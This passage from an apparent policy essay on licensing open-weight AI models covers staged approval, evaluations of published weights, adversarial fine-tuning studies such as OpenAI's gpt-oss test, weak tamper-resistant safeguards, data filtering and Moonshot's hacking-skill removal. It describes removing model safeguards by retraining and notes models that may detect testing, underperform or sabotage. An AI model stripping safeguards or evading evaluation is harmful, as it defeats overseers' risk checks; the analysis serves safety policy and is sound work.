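The third term is the hardest to draft. Fixed tests protect the developer from arbitrary changes, but testers may discover a danger that no annex covers. The authority should be able to add a test for a danger that came to light after it granted the licence, if it publishes its reasons. A US authority might not be able to do so quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that a federal agency can need up to 208 days to get clearance to collect new information from companies, and it may have to start again each time it updates its safety requirements. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure.

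The 90-day deadline, which matches the period the Romney bill gave officials for a review, would have little effect without a consequence for missing it. If the authority misses it, the weights should stay private, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision and perhaps to claim compensation for the delay. Approval should not be automatic, because that would bring back the bill's presumption of approval.

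The second term follows Mark and Scher's advice that lawmakers specify when a developer's entitlement begins. Once someone holds a licence, the government usually has to grant a hearing before taking it away, although courts allow faster action when the public is in imminent danger, as with the seizure of diseased food. A hearing after weights are published would come too late to help the public, so any dispute has to take place before the approval.

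Reconsideration makes sense because, as Thinking Machines points out, a model can become less risky while it is held back, as defenses improve. As with a commitment that expires, the authority would have to run new tests before changing its decision. The seventh term could reasonably list the changes that lead Tse and colleagues to call for new tests. It would also state whether approval of one model extends to later models the developer builds on the same base.

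### What preparation adds to the worked example

In the earlier example, an untested model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing a safe model was worth 100, publishing a dangerous one was worth −900, and hosting either was worth 40. Now suppose a developer that plans to publish prepares the model well enough to cut the chance of danger to 2%. The value of a binding promise to publish then rises from 0 to 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 80.

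Using the same test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, raises the average value further. Out of 1,000 prepared models, the authority would publish 882 safe ones and 4 dangerous ones, and keep the other 114 on hosted access. The published safe models add 88.2 to the average, the published dangerous ones subtract 3.6, and the hosted ones add 4.6. The total is 89.2, before deductions for preparation, testing and delay.

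| Chance that the model is dangerous | Promise to publish | Promise to withhold | Publish only if the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, without preparation | 0 | 40 | 69.8 |
| 5%, with partly successful preparation | 50 | 40 | 81.9 |
| 2%, with successful preparation | 80 | 40 | 89.2 |

Preparation makes the test less valuable. It reduced the test's advantage over the best choice the authority could make in advance from 29.8 to 9.2. A developer that had certainly reduced the danger to 2% could fairly complain if the burden of the second review exceeded 9.2.

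But nobody can be certain that the preparation will work when the authority approves training. If it has a three in four chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing, a promise to publish is worth 60 and deciding after testing is worth 84.3, so the advantage of testing grows to 24.3. Much of the value of the second decision comes from finding out whether the preparation worked.

The result also assumes that testers spot danger as well in prepared models as in others, which may be too optimistic. Preparation could remove the obvious dangers and leave the subtle ones. If testers caught only 40% of the dangerous models that remained, the tested decision would be worth 81.6, barely more than publishing everything. If they caught fewer than about 31%, it would be worth less than publishing everything, because the value lost to false alarms would exceed the harm the test prevented.

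### Cost, momentum and lasting refusals

Two reviews cost more than one, and nuclear companies complained about this long ago. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* says the agency created an alternative in 1989 to make licensing more efficient and predictable. A company can now apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, attributes the change to concern that a company could invest heavily in construction and then not receive an operating licence.

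Companies could still build nuclear plants under the older procedure. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98% of the American plants now operating went through it, though that figure leaves out plants that companies abandoned or never proposed. A combined licence is also a poor fit for frontier models, because engineers can examine a reactor's design before anyone builds it, but nobody can tell from a training plan what a model will be able to do. An AI authority would do better to save money by limiting the second review to the most capable models.

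Staged access has running costs too. Özcan and colleagues want developers to prepare a "staged-release playbook" that includes downloads for verified researchers and closed environments where others can use a model without getting its weights. They acknowledge that these need continuing investment and monitoring. A company that already hosts its models has most of the necessary infrastructure, but one that only publishes weights would have to build it or pay a hosting company.

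A more serious worry is that the provisional plan will become an entitlement in practice. The dissenting justices in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* warned that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The commission eventually let the Lake Erie reactor run, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, without injuring anyone. One accident cannot show that momentum decided the matter, but the dissenters' reasoning applies more strongly to open weights, because the authority cannot shut them down after release. Telling the developer at the start that approval is uncertain helps in court, but it does not remove the pressure on officials.

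Preparation limits the damage if officials do give in. In the worked example, an authority that approves every model gets 80 if the developers have prepared well and 0 if they have not. The authority should therefore inspect the preparation during training, when it can still stop the run, rather than rely on the final review to catch problems. It could also give the second decision to a body that had no part in the first and so could refuse without admitting a mistake.

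The closed default may also become permanent. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too capable to open safely in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and they think this may be the safest course. The sixth term in the example licence only requires the authority to reconsider, so it could refuse again. Even if it approves release after 12 months, newer models may have overtaken this one by then. The developer would then have lost most of the business it hoped for, although researchers might still find the weights useful.

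Verified downloads could make a long refusal easier to accept, because scientists could work with the weights while the public waited. Özcan and colleagues compare them to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. But a single leak by any verified researcher would permanently undo the authority's refusal to publish the weights. A closed environment on the provider's computers is safer, though it limits what researchers can do.

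## What tests of a finished model show about its published weights

A second decision can't be more reliable than the tests it is based on. The authority needs to know what people could do with the weights on their own machines, which can differ greatly from how the same model behaves on its provider's computers.

### Why tests of a hosted model understate the danger

Published weights retain the model's training to refuse some requests, but they don't include the provider's separate filters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts the cost of removing that training at a few hundred dollars of computing. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, counted 7,000 open models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed.

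Refusals also make it harder to measure what a model can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave models tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military uses. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Those refusals are reassuring about the hosted service, but an authority could learn very little from them about Claude's weights, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

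In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability a model's refusals can hide. They compared each of five Meta Llama-3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, with versions whose safeguards they had removed. For each version, they multiplied the share of dangerous requests about biological weapons that the model answered by its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

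The knowledge score rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the versions without safeguards answered as many as 95%. At 95%, the combined score would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the originals.

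The safety gap therefore widened with size. An authority that tested only the original models would have missed this, because the larger ones had more knowledge but were also better at refusing, so the combined score stayed roughly flat.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their knowledge questions were harmless, so a model that did well on them might still do badly on a real weapons problem. They studied only one other model family, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and neither family had safeguards designed to survive retraining. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One method lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in larger models. Another method caused almost no damage.

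### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testers can estimate the real risk more accurately through adversarial fine-tuning. They train a copy of the model until it stops refusing, then measure what it can do. In the more demanding version, they also train the copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task before measuring it.

OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They asked whether this attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also asked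 whether gpt-oss would add much to what other models already offered.

The study covered biology and hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the High level there. Wallace and colleagues first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. They trained one copy to answer biology questions with a web browser and another to solve 264 puzzles from hacking contests. They compared these models with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already placed below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

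The four main biology tests gave these results for the retrained copy.

| Test | Task | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
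| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in experiments that are not described online | Worse | Clearly better |

The free-response test shows why the retraining mattered. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. On finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the copy remained below expert level even after extra training on that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained copies did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

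Retraining made much less difference to hacking ability. The retrained copy did slightly better on the hardest contest puzzles, but the gain could have been chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from weaknesses not specific to hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

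OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but judged the extra risk small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

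OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so its study probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But a determined attacker might get more out of the weights than OpenAI did, because the study's training set was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and its testers gave the model only simple tools.

The margin was also narrow in biology. The retrained copy was close to o3, which counted as below High, but only weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, so that developers would at least no longer set the threshold themselves.

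### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines assessed its two Inkling models in 2026 with more outside help. Its internal tests measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge. Further tests covered direct requests for harmful material, misuse when the model could operate other software, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

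Four organizations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined how it responded to vulnerable people, for example in conversations about suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. None found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and those that tested safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

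Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' retraining of Inkling appears to have been milder than OpenAI's retraining of its own model. Thinking Machines says it trained the altered versions to comply, while OpenAI also trained its copies to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close Inkling came to the other models or how large a difference would have mattered to the company.

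Inkling was an easier case because it was not at the frontier. Testers can show fairly convincingly that a model is no better than several that anyone can already download, but they could not use that comparison to clear the first model to reach a new level of ability. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

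### Few developers test this way

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six reports included some information about removing unsafe material from training data, but only the gpt-oss report included tests of the effects of tampering with the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that the companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed, though developers may run tests that they do not report.

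Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (published by the research organization RAND, May 2026) that developers still use evaluation practices designed mainly for hosted models. They propose four approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 open-weight model families they checked, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none.

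An authority that decided after testing would therefore have to specify the tests itself. It would also have few earlier results to compare a new model with, at least until several developers had gone through the same procedure.

### Safeguards that seemed durable

A developer might argue that its model is fit to publish because its safeguards survive retraining. Researchers have proposed many methods for adding such safeguards to a trained model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked two of the best known in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

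The paper introducing the first method, RepNoise, reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test five times for each setting, with slight random variation in the retraining. In two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

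The second method, TAR, makes a model unlearn knowledge about weapons and then hardens it against relearning. Its inventors claimed it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The protected model scored about 25% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, no better than guessing. When the inventors tried three of their original attacks, the score stayed there in two and rose to about 45% in the third. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the highest score for each exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

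The inventors' figures were accurate and fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, but each was a single result, and an attacker can keep trying and use the best copy. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of missing the danger, and one who runs it five times still has a 17% chance. For someone who has the weights and tries 20 times, the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a thousand.

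Qi and colleagues also found that an early version of TAR still had much of the knowledge it had supposedly lost. Its score rose from 25% to more than 45% when they changed the format of the questions. A later version fixed this and would have looked successful to an authority that checked only the weapons test. But it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74% to about 5%.

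Newer safeguards have had similar trouble. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested protected models against well-known attacks that involve no retraining. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The safeguards' designers had focused on retraining and had not systematically tested against these simpler attacks.

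Claims about durability are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), a project to standardize such tests, criticizes researchers for using different attacks, assumptions and measures. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other people test them. Even a safeguard that lasted for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates a cost of about $200 for 10,000 steps on a fairly small model. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes as models grow, so it is unclear whether safeguards would be much harder to remove from a frontier model.

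Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly what a safeguard has withstood, as makers of safes do. One common rating means that a safe can resist an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to a shopkeeper who expects the police to arrive by then, but such a rating is less useful for published weights because nobody will interrupt the person working on them.

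### What testers cannot see before release

People will use published weights with tools and methods that did not exist when testers examined the model. An inexpensive way to make Llama 3.1 405B reason at length, for example, appeared months after its release. Casper and colleagues call this hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers understand it poorly for open-weight models.

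Testers can allow for some later gains in a model's abilities by trying the methods they expect people to use. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of getting more out of the hacking model, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for a rich attacker searching public software for flaws, but so many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system. The estimate reflects 2025 costs, so if computing became ten times cheaper, the same weights would be more useful to an attacker.

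A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or perform below its ability. Apollo Research looked for such awareness in Inkling, but Thinking Machines published no figure for how often it occurred. Adversarial fine-tuning should help reveal hidden skills, because it trains the model to do as well as it can on the dangerous task. It would help less with a tendency such as sabotage, which testers may never trigger. An authority should therefore be more cautious about a test that finds no dangerous tendencies than about one that finds no dangerous knowledge.

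### How often the tests are wrong

Researchers have measured some kinds of error in these tests. Wallace and colleagues report that chance could change some of their scores by several percentage points, especially in hacking, so they could not always tell which of two models was better. Qi and colleagues showed how much a result can change when testers repeat an attack or reword the questions.

An authority would most want to know what share of dangerous models a full evaluation clears and what share of safe ones it flags. Neither the gpt-oss study nor the Inkling assessment reports these rates, and it is hard to see how either could have. Measuring them would require a set of models whose true danger was already known, and nobody can establish that by letting novices try to build a biological weapon. The worked example therefore had to use invented figures. In that example, tests had to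 catch at least 48% of dangerous models to justify publishing the models that passed, and nobody can say with confidence that real tests do.

An authority could measure part of the error by having one team train a dangerous ability into a model and conceal it, then asking independent testers to evaluate the model without telling them what to look for. After enough trials, the authority would know how often testers found that kind of ability. The result would not cover dangers that the first team had not imagined.

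The available evidence suggests that a test result showing danger deserves more trust than one showing none. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible" with existing methods. Krueger's statement seems about right for models that are ahead of everything already published, but it is a little too strong for models well behind the frontier, since testers can show that such a model adds little to what people already have.

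### What the authority could have predicted

Some of these findings were foreseeable when training began. An official could have predicted that people would be able to remove an open model's refusals and that a larger model would know more about dangerous subjects. Wallace and colleagues did not expect retraining to change gpt-oss's general abilities dramatically, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively.

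When a developer is catching up with others, an authority can also forecast the new model's abilities quite well from tests of other models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills when the institute tested it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and on narrow hacking tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. An authority that knew the results for the leading closed models could have made a reasonable guess about GLM-5.2's hacking skills before anyone tested it.

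Forecasts based on a model's size and past trends are least reliable at the frontier. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen in its tests. GLM-5.3 then surprised even its developer. Tests of the finished models revealed these changes, which an official relying on forecasts would probably have missed.

Evaluation therefore adds least for a model less capable than others already on the market, which may need only a short check against the forecast. It adds most for a frontier model, but mainly when testers find a danger. If they find none, the authority has learned that one group of testers could not make the model dangerous with that year's methods. This might justify wider hosted access, but it is weak evidence for publishing the weights, because people will go on modifying them for years.

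## How an early decision changes the way a model is trained

Testers can only measure a model that a developer has already built, but the protections that last longest in published weights have to be added during training. Developers can add refusals and filters on users' requests later, but *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of work by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, points out that these can plausibly work only where the developer monitors how people use the model.

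A company that expects to keep its weights private can rely on monitoring, so it has little reason to build other safeguards into the model. If it learns after training that the weights will become public, it loses the monitoring and may have to train the model again to add those safeguards.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to try to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon.

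The team started with 24,453 documents on the subject and had an existing language model list the technical terms in them. A program then searched every document in the training set for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks, so they stayed in. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. The team removed every document that the classifier scored above a set threshold and substituted other documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.

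The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed, because a word search takes little computation and the classifier read only the documents that the search had flagged. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The classifier would have kept nearly half of the flagged documents in the last stage of training, so the strict filter probably discarded a good deal of harmless text about biology.

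O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on a test of weapons-related biology in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

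It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on weapons-related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a well-meaning user might do, quickly undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

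The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which someone could rent for about a hundred dollars. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. The filter was a large improvement on other safeguards, but this experiment cannot show that it would stop an attacker with that budget.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well because the abstracts contained the answers. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the missing information in the prompt.

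O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little help. That is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question. But a real weapons project would involve combining many papers and working out why an experiment failed, and a frontier model given those papers might help a novice a great deal. A model with 6.9 billion weights is too weak to show whether it would.

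### Filtering in larger models

Anthropic ran its own experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. The paper describes the models' size only as "medium". Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

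This result is weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge, so their experiment supports filtering more strongly for hosted models than for open ones.

They also found that a filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. Their most accurate classifier on artificial examples, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes handling this uncertainty strictly, by scoring each text with two classifiers and keeping the worse score. This catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text.

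Filtering seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes. In the largest, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. They could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions, so a developer can both filter the data and teach refusals.

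O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, is less optimistic. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". The two views can both be right because they concern different things. Rathi and Radford measured how much a model fails to learn, which grows with scale. O'Brien is concerned with what a model can do once someone gives it the missing text, and a more capable model makes better use of it. Filtering a frontier model's training data might therefore leave a wider gap in its knowledge and still give less protection.

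### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering withholds the knowledge from every user of the model, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted a full model for trusted customers and a filtered one for publication would have to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get both from one training run.

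GRAM adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the shared weights. Virology text always trains the virology module but trains the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialized knowledge collects in the module. During ordinary training, the developer also occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared weights work with or without it. After training, the developer can keep each module for vetted users or delete it. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

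In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data, with almost no loss elsewhere. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions they compared would have taken five times as much computing. GRAM performed close to filtering at every size they tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

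Modules also tolerate labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Roland and colleagues left half of the training text unlabeled, as might happen if a classifier missed much of it. The filtered models then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. For GRAM the figure was 60%, which is still high, but much of it is probably general skill with language, which helps with text on any subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an earlier method to confine biology to removable weights in a model trained on Wikipedia, and also did better than filtering when some labels were wrong.

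Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. This would suit an authority that wants to decide after the trained model is evaluated, because the developer could host the complete model and still have a safer version ready to publish. The developer would still have to prepare early, since the modules have to be in the model when training starts.

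The evidence is thin for such an important use, though. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used some 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text but not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks, and they do not know whether post-training would blur the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

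### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove a dangerous ability from a model near the frontier. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks that the model practiced by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

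The company then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives these scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
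| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that breaks into four out of five such programs is still a very capable hacking tool, and Moonshot announced it with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November.

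*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot says it succeeded because the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Without the removal, the model would also have beaten DeepSeek's open model.

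Refusals would probably not have done much better. British and American government testers had examined K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks.

One explanation for the modest effect is that hacking depends on general skills. Scientists learned through experiments which mutations let a virus spread through the air, and a model that has never read about those mutations would find it very hard to deduce them. By contrast, a software flaw is in the code, which the model was given in Moonshot's test. To exploit the flaw, the model has to read a program closely, form a guess, test it and keep trying. A good programming assistant needs the same skills, so removing them would have ruined the product. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues more broadly that models can reason and combine what they know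 to produce unsafe behavior even when all of their training data is safe.

But Moonshot's comparison may understate the effect of filtering. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and these accounts give no indication that Moonshot repeated K3's first long training run without security material, so part of the 81% may come from knowledge that K3 already had. A developer that filtered from the start of training might get a lower score, but the score would have to fall a long way to make a real difference to safety.

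Filtering training data therefore looks promising for withholding specialized facts that are hard to work out, such as those behind some biological weapons, but much less so for preventing skills that develop from general reasoning. An authority should not accept filtering as a safeguard against every danger.

### When the developer needs to know

These experiments support telling developers early that a model's weights may be published. How early depends on the dangerous ability. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, so a developer that wants to leave virology out of the training data needs that notice before pretraining starts. K3.1 Pro gained most of its hacking skill after pretraining, so Moonshot could still act once the base model was finished. For abilities gained that late, telling the developer before post-training may be enough.

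Early notice also helps only with dangers someone has foreseen. Moonshot's case suggests that developers should keep checking during training and be ready to remove data partway through.

A developer can do all of this without a binding promise to publish, because filtering has the same effect on the model either way. A developer that filters its data can later choose to host the model or publish it, while one that does not may only be able to host. In the theory of irreversible choice, filtering creates an option. A binding promise to publish would give up that option, and the Kimi result suggests that the developer may well need it.

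A binding promise to withhold the weights would remove much of the reason to filter the training data. If a thief leaked the weights, the public would get a model with all its dangerous knowledge intact. An authority that demands such a promise should probably still require the developer to filter out the most dangerous subjects.

The best argument for a binding promise to publish is that a developer has less reason to spend money on preparing for publication if it may never get permission. But an authority can require this preparation as a condition of the first stage of a two-step licence and decide on publication later.

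It would then have to check that the developer had done the work, which is hard to do from public documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Inspectors would need to see the filter and samples of the data before training begins, because a gap they find afterwards may be impossible to close without retraining the model.

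### The cost for a model that stays closed

If developers have to prepare for publication and the authority then refuses it, some of the effort is wasted. On a training run that cost $100 million, a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would add less than $1 million in computing costs, though building and checking it would also take skilled staff.

The worked example gives a rough idea of when preparation is worthwhile. Preparation raised the value of a tested release from 69.8 to 89.2, a gain of 19.4, but a model that stays on hosted access is worth 40 either way. If the expense and any lost usefulness together subtract 3, preparation is worthwhile on average when the chance that the authority will seriously consider publication is above about 15%. The true threshold would be lower because the example assumes that hosting is perfectly safe, whereas in practice filtering also protects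 a hosted model against users who get around its refusals.

Companies already seem to find filtering training data worthwhile for closed models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had used some filtering for GPT-4o, which it hosts, as well as for the open gpt-oss.

The loss of useful knowledge could matter more than the money. A hosted model trained without virology is a poor assistant for a vaccine laboratory. Filtering has the weakness that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could take advantage of this by connecting the model to a restricted database for trusted users. Removable modules would serve the same purpose if they proved reliable in large models.

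Hacking is a harder case because security teams want the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that capable open models help organizations repair old software that nobody else examines. A company that expected only to host its model would rather keep these skills in it and monitor who uses them. It could still prepare for publication by splitting the model after the first long training run and giving only one version the security training. The other version would need its own post-training, which is expensive for a model like K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's scores suggest that this version would still be good at hacking. An authority should therefore hesitate to require a split from a developer that has no firm plan to publish.

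## Whether developers keep to their release plans

A licensing authority that lets a developer prepare for one kind of release has to consider whether the developer will later choose another. Those who argue for early commitments predict that developers often will, and that pressure after training will push them toward publishing the weights. Developers have announced release plans, and kept or changed them, since at least 2019, so their record can be compared with this prediction, although none of the plans was legally binding.

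### OpenAI's GPT-2 and gpt-oss

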